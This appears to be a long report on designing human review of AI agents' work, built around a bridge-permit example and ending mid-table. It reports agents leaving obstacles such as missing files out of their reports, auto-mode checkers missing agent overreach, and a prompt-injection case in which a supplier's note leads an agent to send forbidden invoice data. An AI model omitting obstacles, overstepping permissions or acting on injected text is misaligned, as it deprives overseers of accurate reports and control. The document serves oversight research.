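Developers have made agents behave better without always making their reports more complete. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

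A missing file can matter more to a signatory than a mistake in the analysis. Suppose the bridge agent can't open the latest inspection report and uses the one from four years earlier. Every figure on the agent's page may match its source, and the calculation may be correct. The engineer could notice the old date if the page gives it, but she wouldn't learn that a newer report exists. OpenAI's results don't show why the models left obstacles out. Training that rewards reports of finished work would produce this pattern, but so might a tendency to summarise only what was done.

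The finding that instructions helped is encouraging because every organisation can write instructions, while most can't retrain a model. The transport department could require its agent to list, above the recommendation, every file it looked for and failed to open, every step it skipped and every substitute it used. However, the instructions are part of the product rather than the model, so a department that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 doesn't get the ones in Codex. Instructions that worked with one version of the model may also work less well with the next.

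The department can test this with little work by removing the latest inspection report from 50 old cases, running the agent on each and counting how many of its reports mention the missing file. If all 50 do, the department can be about 95% confident that the agent would omit such an obstacle in fewer than 6% of similar cases. It should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model. It should also vary the obstacle, because an agent that mentions a missing file may not mention that a structural program crashed twice before giving a result.

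Organisations also produce their own training data. Every permit an engineer signs or sends back is a label that someone could later use to improve the agent, and a supplier may ask for these labels because collecting them takes no extra work. Using them as a reward would train the agent to win approval from that department's engineers. The department would do better to supply the independent analyses it commissions for a sample of bridges, and the cases in which an engineer found that the agent had left something out.

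## Choosing which decisions reach the signatory, and how many

An honest, checkable record is of little use to a signatory who has no time to read it. The engineer needs about 15 minutes just for the sums in the bridge record, while an agent that takes four minutes per record could write 360 in a day. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports that Anthropic found even its non-technical employees would need more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. An organisation therefore has to choose which of an agent's decisions a person will judge. If it sends the signatory everything, she will read only some of it carefully, and which parts may depend on when she gets tired.

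### One dangerous command among many routine ones

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people judge these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

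The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but they refused only about 5% after 50 or more other requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. Fatigue probably explains some of the decline, though, since software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests.

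The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, a gain of less than one percentage point. A tired person looking for the same dangers as the software therefore adds very little.

We can't use the 5% to estimate how often an engineer would catch her agent's errors. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and would not have been held responsible if a command did damage. An engineer who could lose her licence should check more carefully, but her agent's errors are also harder to see, because a missing lane closure doesn't look dangerous the way a command to delete a database does.

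Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't work but asks for more independent confirmation. He also points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

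Anthropic's data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Limited attention is part of the problem, but many requests also give the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

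### Plans and single actions

Claude Code can also draft a plan and ask the user to approve it before editing anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about plans, but there are other explanations.

People may reject a plan that contains no mistake. In Anthropic's documentation, the only way to refuse a plan is "No, keep planning", after which the user tells Claude what to change. Someone who likes the plan but wants another feature would choose the same option. Plans also tend to come from harder tasks. xAI's *Plan Mode*, a guide to another coding agent, recommends planning for ambiguous or high-impact work and skipping it for obvious fixes. Finally, plans give people more information than permission requests do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*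 (2026) notes that most permission requests in current products show only a raw command on a single line.

A plan also contains more things to object to. Suppose it has 16 steps, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance that she objects to at least one is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

So the whole difference could arise without any extra thought per step. An experiment could test this by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for half of the users and in a single request for the rest.

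A survey of 203 developers offers some independent evidence that the unit of review matters. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that someone can review an agent's finished work carefully without paying the same attention to the steps that produced it.

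The developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Reviewing a plan lets the user catch misunderstandings and bad approaches before the agent does the work, while reviewing a request to run one command rarely does.

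Plans also suit adoption better than single actions, which often come with no reasons. In the trial where a coin flip chose the agent's side, the four analytical choices predicted most of the final recommendations. A plan that listed those choices, with the alternatives, would have let the analysts judge them together before seeing any results. Approval covers only what is in the plan, so the agent has to get new approval to change the measure or the method.

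### Reducing the number of decisions

An organisation can screen an agent's actions automatically, review a sample of them, group related actions under one plan, or reserve certain decisions for people. Most organisations will need to combine these methods.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic screen for an agent's actions. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without a check by a second model. That model gives most other actions a quick yes-or-no check, and reasons at length only about those that fail it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the second model so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's internal use, the screen blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, but it missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far.

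In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who tells an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A screen is therefore least dependable when it must judge what the person responsible wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

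The organisation also needs to control the screening criteria. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) warns that the main alternative to constant requests is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over. The transport department could screen bridge permits largely by its own rules on evidence, such as requiring a weighbridge ticket.

Sampling is better for measuring an agent's quality than for stopping its errors. If a reviewer checks a random 20 of 200 decisions, she can estimate how often the agent is wrong, but on average 90% of its errors will be in the decisions she doesn't check. Li, Liu and colleagues recommend sampled audits for work such as sorting content or making recommendations, where checks can cover only part of what makes an output correct. Sampling works best when the organisation can undo bad decisions after finding them.

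Grouping helps when the harm comes from several actions that look harmless one at a time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A reviewer can see the problem only if they know what the agent put in the file and what the user forbade.

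In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them harmful. People who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions, the exact details of the action and a chronological log of the agent's earlier actions approved 32.5%. People who saw another format, which connected the facts from the log in a statement of their combined effect, approved 24.2%.

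After adjustment, the combined statement did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the difference could be chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Most of the improvement came from giving people the instructions, details and history at all. The median decision took 33 seconds with the combined statement and 16 with the short description. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the statement or the log. Designers who group an agent's actions should therefore keep the groups small enough for the reviewer to follow how one step leads to the next.

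Irreversible actions seem rare enough that reserving them for people could be practical. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person would have to judge about one action in 125. That figure relies on Claude's classifications, though, and nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where it is often easy to restore an earlier version. Anthropic also looked at each action on its own, so the count could miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission requests show whether the user could undo the action, which would at least make irreversible actions stand out.

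Decisions that involve values are harder to pick out automatically, because they can look technical. An agent might treat whether to count every farm equally or in proportion to its production as a setting, although it is a choice about whose results matter. The designer can list such choices before the agent starts, and some need judging only once. The grants officer, for example, could set the weights before the agent ranks any businesses, instead of approving forty scores that depend on weights she never considered.

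### How far apart to place checkpoints

When an agent works through a long task, the organisation also has to decide how many steps it may take between checks. Li, Liu and colleagues derive a limit from the agent's reliability. If each step has at least a probability *p* of being correct, a stretch of *L* steps is entirely correct with a probability of at least *p* to the power *L*. The organisation chooses a target τ for that probability, and the longest stretch that meets it is

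L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where ln is the natural logarithm and the brackets mean taking the whole part. With a step reliability of 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the ratio is 13.5, so the agent may take 13 steps before a check. A task of 200 steps would need 16 checks, including one at the end.

The limit is very sensitive to both the target and the step reliability. If the target rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 2 steps. If the step reliability rises to 0.99 and the target stays at 0.5, the limit becomes 68. An organisation that overestimates its agent's reliability by a few percentage points could therefore let it run unchecked for several times as many steps as it should.

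The formula assumes that every stretch starts from a correct state and that each step has the stated reliability whenever the earlier steps in that stretch were correct. The steps don't have to be independent. The organisation has to define a step, which may include the agent's own corrections, and measure its reliability on the task. The definition of "correct" also has to cover irreversible consequences, because a later check can't restore a deleted database.

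The spacing formula doesn't account for how reliable the checks are. Li, Liu and colleagues assume, in their example of a 100-step task with eight checkpoints, that the checker finds and corrects an error 99% of the time. The chance that at least one checkpoint leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8%. If the checker succeeds only 70% of the time, the same calculation gives a limit of 72%. Both figures are worst cases under the model, but the 13-step spacing isn't safe with a reviewer who misses most errors.

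The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) choose checkpoints that minimise the total time a task takes, including the time people need to check the work, find an error and wait for the agent to redo it. They tested this on 48 people supervising a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. Nearly all the saving came from tasks with an early error, which the checks shortened by about 29%, while tasks with a late error took 4.5% longer.

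A signatory risks more than lost time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. The system in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) also has the agent review its own work after events such as a tool failure or an ambiguity with real consequences. If a consequential choice is still unresolved, the agent asks the user. For the bridge agent, such events matter more than a fixed count of 13. It should wait for the engineer to confirm its inputs before it calculates, and it should also stop whenever it can't open a file it needs.

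### What four hours of review can catch

A simple calculation shows why the choice of decisions matters so much:

expected catches = errors among the decisions reviewed × catch rate

Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions while preparing a bridge permit, such as which report to use, how to model a support and what traffic to allow for. Four of them are wrong. The engineer has four hours, enough to spend 72 seconds on each of the 200 decisions or 12 minutes on each of 20. The catch rates below are assumptions. The 5% comes from the late part of the testers' sessions, and the 70% is a guess at what a fresh, competent reviewer could catch.

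| What she reviews | Errors among them | Catch rate | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 decisions | 4 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 20 well-chosen decisions | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 20 decisions at random | 0.4 on average | 70% | 0.28 |
| 20 badly chosen decisions | 0 | 70% | 0 |

If she reviews 20 well-selected decisions, she catches about ten times as many errors as she would by rushing through all 200 in the same four hours. If the 20 are chosen at random, she does hardly better than by rushing. Nearly all of the gain depends on a selection step that puts three of the four errors in front of her, and whoever designs that step doesn't know where the errors are. Even with a good selection, an average of 1.9 errors remain, one among the decisions she never sees and 0.9 among those she reviews.

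It is better to select decisions by how much the result would change if they were different than by the agent's confidence, because an agent that is confidently wrong would keep its worst errors from the signatory. The structural program can calculate that the rating falls from 1.15 to 0.97 if the other lane stays open, so the traffic assumption belongs on her list even if the agent had no doubts about it. Decisions for which the agent cites no source, or substitutes an old report for a missing one, also belong there. This method still misses options that nobody thought to calculate.

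She can test the selection by spending one of her four hours on each permit checking five decisions chosen at random from those left out. If only one of the 180 decisions left out for each permit is wrong, the 300 she checks over 60 permits should contain one or two errors. If she finds ten, the selection is missing far more than the department assumed. Planted errors could also test it.

The engineer can review only some of the decisions because she signs one permit and can rely on well-tested tools for some of its contents. If the 200 decisions were separate refusals of insurance claims, each requiring a doctor's own judgment, a doctor who reviewed 20 and signed all 200 would repeat what Cigna's doctors did.

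## Designing the review so that the signatory forms a judgment

The engineer could still spend all 12 minutes she has for each decision agreeing with the agent. Whether she forms her own judgment depends partly on what she sees first, what she has to write down and who might question her.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the agent left out

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contradictory information, and omission errors, in which the clinician fails to act because the system didn't prompt it. The engineer would make a commission error if she followed the agent's advice to approve the crossing despite having a report of heavy corrosion, and an omission error if she never asked about the other lane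 because it wasn't on the agent's page.

In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that announced events. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time. Students without the aid noticed the same events 97% of the time, although both groups could see the gauges.

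*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which attributes both errors to how people divide their attention. People are most likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds. Telling a busy engineer to be careful is unlikely to help much, because it doesn't tell her what to check.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

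Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors' top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others, a difference of 18.3 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three faulty cases, the difference there was about 37 points. But the other doctors had good advice on every case, so some of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather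 than harm from bad advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, committing to an answer before they saw an AI's answer and its sources. They could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

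In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. They rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had persuaded may have rated them more generously. Either way, doctors who had written down the right answer beforehand often switched to a wrong one when they thought a source supported it.

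In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI results misled pathologists in 12 of 5,264 assessments. That is only 0.2% of all the assessments, but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. Wrong AI advice overturned a right judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, while right advice corrected a wrong one in only 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

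There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, which were almost indistinguishable from the notes of doctors who didn't have the chatbot. The doctors may have used their own judgment, or they may have taken little notice of the chatbot.

### Designs that delay or withhold the answer

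Several experiments have varied whether and when people see an AI's answer. The order in which people see information can matter even without an AI. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after seeing an arbitrary number and some background facts. On average, their estimates were about 51% of the way from that number to the true value when they saw the number first, and 68% when they saw the facts first.

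*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its answer and explanation at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

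An agent can also ask questions instead of stating conclusions. The bridge agent might replace "The bridge can carry the truck because no other vehicle will be on it" with "What else could be on the bridge during the crossing?" *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with people judging whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid.

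*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Tim Miller, 2023) makes a more ambitious proposal, "evaluative AI". The system helps narrow down the options and supplies evidence for and against any option the person wants to consider, but it doesn't necessarily recommend one. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on house prices, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) on people's incomes, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) on word puzzles.

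| Design | People and task | Benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, wait, or click to see the AI's answer | 199, meals | When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 27% of the time, against 8% if they saw its answer at once | No gain in overall accuracy, and the system seemed more complex |
| Questions in place of explanations | 204, arguments | People were better at spotting flawed arguments than with explanations or no help | The AI was always right |
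| Evidence on every option, always shown | 302, house prices | People agreed with 53% of the AI's wrong answers, against 74% with a recommendation | They disagreed with 24% of its right answers, against 18% |
| Evidence for and against, shown on request | 375, incomes | No significant improvement | 52 seconds per case, against 41 with a bare recommendation or no AI |
| Evidence without a recommendation | 290, word puzzles | People required about as much evidence as they did without AI | 49 seconds per case, against 29 with a recommendation, for the same accuracy |

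In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the questions that the AI got wrong. Delaying the AI's answer therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to its wrong suggestions. Results didn't differ significantly between answering first, waiting and clicking. People who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a department shouldn't choose a review design by asking engineers which one they prefer.

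The benefits were also uneven. On the harder task of naming both the right ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who don't, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Danry and colleagues' AI was always right, so their result doesn't show whether questions protect people from an AI's mistakes. An agent that had overlooked the other lane wouldn't ask about it. In a later test, *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI reduced people's trust in it, which would be an improvement only if they had trusted it too much.

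Whether a recommendation does more harm than good depends on how often it is wrong. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on half the questions. Showing evidence instead of a recommendation avoided 20.6 wrong agreements for every 100 wrong answers, but added 6.6 wrong disagreements for every 100 right ones. If *e* is the AI's error rate, the two effects balance when

20.6 × e = 6.6 × (1 − e), so e = 24%

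If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong less than a quarter of the time, people would make fewer errors with the recommendation than without it. This calculation treats both errors as equally serious. A permit office wouldn't, because needlessly stopping a truck causes a delay, while wrongly letting it cross could bring down the bridge. The calculation also assumes that anyone who avoids the AI's wrong answer finds the right one. On one question, the evidence pointed to the wrong price range, and every participant chose that range.

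Kornowicz didn't find the gain in accuracy that Le and colleagues had found, but his study wasn't an exact repeat. His participants judged only four cases and had to click to see the evidence, and more than a third of them skipped this step in at least one case. Another of his findings matters more to a signatory, because an engineer who has to defend a permit needs to be able to name the facts that guided her decision. Afterwards, participants who had worked without AI named an average of 3.1 facts about the person, such as age or education, that had guided their estimate. Those with any form of AI help, including evidence alone, named an average of between 1.6 and 2.0.

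Benk and Miller looked at how much evidence people need before they say yes, which an accuracy figure can hide. Suppose half of all permit recommendations are sound. One engineer approves 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones, while a stricter colleague approves 70% and 10%. Both are right 80% of the time, but the lenient engineer lets through three times as many unsafe crossings. Researchers measure this threshold as

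c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of sound recommendations she approves, F is the share of unsound ones she approves, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The lenient engineer's threshold is −0.38 and her colleague's is +0.38. In the experiment, a recommendation lowered people's threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they tested laypeople. They can say only that people who knew more about the task didn't keep a stricter threshold.

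### Keeping the signatory's view from the agent

A trial with doctors makes the case for judging before seeing the AI's analysis less clear. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who wrote their own first. Among doctors who followed the instructions, judging first also took about 92 seconds longer per case.

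The AI scored 87% alone, and a test with an AI that strong favours whichever order gives the AI more influence. Experts who judge first can also hold their own view too firmly. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. An organisation that cares only about average accuracy might therefore let a strong AI go first. But a signatory who must answer for a particular decision has another reason to judge first, because she can't see where she and the agent disagree unless she has a view of her own.

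The trial also showed that the doctor's answers can influence the AI's. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it received her answers along with the case, compared with 3% when it worked first. The AI was told to disregard her answers but didn't always do so, so a doctor could mistake a repetition of her own view for a second opinion.

The engineer should therefore write down her view before she reads the agent's, and keep it out of the agent's files. She still has to give the agent inputs such as the traffic assumption, but she doesn't have to tell it what rating she expects.

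### Double checks that are rarely independent

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, the second nurse works out the drug, dose and patient from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse says, "This is 5 millilitres, isn't it?", she primes the second nurse to agree rather than work out the dose.

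Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*). The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but nurses did an independent one for only 36, or 1%. For 92.5%, the check was primed, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. For the rest, it was incomplete or missing.

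Where the rules required a double check, doing one did not clearly reduce errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, so the 3,296 primed checks took about 350 hours. Where checks were optional, errors were less common when nurses chose to do one (odds ratio 0.71), but those nurses or doses may have differed in other ways. Only 36 of the required checks were independent, too few to show how well independent checking works.

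An engineer who has already read the agent's page has been primed, as the nurse was. She can't forget the rating of 1.15, but she can put the page away, return to the plans and inspection report, and work out a rating without using any of the agent's intermediate figures. She can also write down what would make her refuse the crossing and look for it. Buçinca and colleagues include explicitly ruling out an alternative among the techniques that make people think more analytically. She should record that she saw the agent's answer first, so that nobody later counts her review as independent. If the permit requires an independent check, the department has to ask an engineer who hasn't seen the page.

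### When accountability improves thinking

The engineer knows that her signature makes her accountable, but this may not make her review more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students told they would have to justify their overall performance on a simulated flight task, or the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than other students. In an earlier study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

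Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, explains why the results vary. Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, ask how people reached the decision rather than only how it turned out, know the subject reasonably well, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

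If the engineer knows that her manager wants the permit issued, the easiest way to prepare is to collect reasons for issuing it. If she doesn't know what her audience thinks, she has to prepare for objections from either side. Asking about her process matters because a vehicle crossing the bridge safely is only weak evidence that she reviewed the permit carefully. If she has to answer for her work only when a bridge collapses, she may never have to explain how she does it.

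If she learns only after signing that she must justify her decision, changing her mind would mean admitting a mistake, so she is likely to look for arguments that support what she did. Psychologists call this defensive bolstering. An agent makes it easier because its page has already supplied the arguments. The analysts whose agents took a side based on a coin flip mostly defended their choices by repeating what the agent had written. A department that waits until after an accident to ask for her reasons may get a good defence of the permit but learn little about how she decided.

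A department can also discourage disagreement by accident. If the engineer has to write an explanation only when she overrules the agent, agreeing is less work. Overruling also leaves an explanation on file that can be held against her if the agent turns out to have been right. The department should require her reasons whether she agrees or disagrees.

A signatory needs a way to say that she can't judge yet, and her department has to make that answer acceptable in practice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong. With AI available, hardly anyone declined. People were right about a third as often as they were without it, and their confidence nearly doubled.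 Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people decline more often, but still far less than people without AI, so higher stakes alone aren't enough.

### A review procedure for the bridge permit

The procedure below applies these findings to the transformer permit, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, so the department should try the procedure with its own engineers before requiring it. The department can look for the signs of failure in its records, such as the times the engineer opened each document.

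| Step | Reason | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the engineer starts, tell her that an experienced engineer from another office may ask how she reached her decision, whatever happens to the truck | She is more likely to consider objections if she expects questions from someone whose views she doesn't know | Questions come only after accidents, or engineers know which answer the questioner wants |
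| 2. She reads the application, plans and latest inspection report, then writes down the main risks, the traffic assumption, a rough rating and what would make her refuse | She can notice an omission on the agent's page only if she has some idea of what it should contain | The notes say little more than "looks fine", or she wrote them after opening the agent's page |
| 3. She gives the agent its inputs but not her notes or expected rating | The agent may otherwise repeat her view | The agent agrees with her more often than when someone reruns it from a clean file |
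| 4. She reads the evidence for and against each option, including the open lane and the detour, before she sees the recommendation | A recommendation can lower the amount of evidence she requires | She opens only the evidence for crossing, or skips to the recommendation within seconds |
| 5. She compares the recommendation with her notes and settles each difference from the original documents | A citation that merely looks relevant can talk her out of a right answer | She changes her view to match the agent's without opening the documents |
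| 6. She approves, sets conditions, refuses or records that she can't judge yet, and gives reasons in her own words whether or not she agrees with the agent | Disagreeing shouldn't take more paperwork than agreeing, and she shouldn't have to guess | Her reasons copy the agent's wording, or nobody ever records "can't judge yet" |
| 7. If an error could bring down the bridge and the margin is small, a second engineer works from the original documents without seeing either answer | A primed check takes time and may catch nothing more | The second engineer's notes contain figures that appear only in the agent's record or the first engineer's notes |

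Step 7 could nearly double the engineering time for a permit, so the department will have to reserve it for a few crossings. For the others, the notes from step 2 contain the only judgment anyone forms without seeing the agent's answer. An engineer who is short of time should therefore review fewer of the agent's decisions rather than skip those notes.

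## Checking whether the signatory adopted the reasons

An engineer can complete every step of the review procedure and still sign a conclusion she never evaluated. The department therefore has to check whether the procedure worked, and the easiest figures to collect don't show this reliably.

### Approval rates, override rates and reading times

Suppose two engineers each receive 1,000 recommendations from an agent, and 40 of each engineer's recommendations are wrong. The first engineer reviews them carefully. The second checks only whether each page includes the haulier's phone number and sends back the pages that don't.

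| | Careful engineer | Engineer who doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| Sent back | 28 wrong and 2 sound | About 1 wrong and 29 sound |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 12 | About 39 |

The department can't judge the review from the approval rate, because that rate also reflects the agent's accuracy. The override rate, the other 3%, has the same problem. If the department set a target for overrides, the second engineer could meet it by looking for more missing phone numbers.

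In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls frontier AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) warn against treating the number of stopped decisions as a score. They would rather count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. This is a better measure because it shows that the objections had some effect. But someone would have to read the changes, since correcting a date would count as much as closing a traffic lane.

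Reading time is useful only for identifying reviews that were too short. At Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim, nobody could have reviewed a patient's file, but an engineer who had a page open for 12 minutes may have been on the phone. Even when someone does read the page, it may achieve little, as Wen and colleagues found with faulty programs.

The department can't just ask the engineer whether she understood, either. In experiments Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, then rated it lower after trying to explain how the devices worked.

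### Explaining the decision without the agent's page

The department can give its engineers the same task. After an engineer signs, a colleague from another office takes away the agent's page and asks her why the truck may cross, what she checked herself and which fact worried her most. She keeps the plans and the inspection report, because the task is meant to test her judgment rather than her memory. North Carolina's board already requires engineers to answer questions, and this task puts that duty into practice.

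The colleague should follow up on whatever she answers. If she replies that the bridge has enough capacity, he can ask which girder limits it and what else could be on the bridge. He should also note any reason she gives that wasn't on the agent's page, since she must have got it from somewhere else.

A good explanation from the signatory is weak evidence that she adopted the reasons, because she may be repeating the agent's arguments, as most of the analysts did in the coin-flip trial. Asking her to use her own words doesn't help much, because she can paraphrase arguments she hasn't adopted.

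### Predicting what a changed fact would do

The colleague can change a fact about the bridge and ask the engineer whether she would still approve the crossing. If the agent's page doesn't cover that change, she will find it harder to borrow her answer from the page. This resembles the reconstruction test for records, except that the colleague checks her answer against the engineering rather than against what the agent would do.

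The questions below use the record for the transformer permit, in which the rating was 1.15 and anything below 1 meant refusal.

| Changed fact | Right answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
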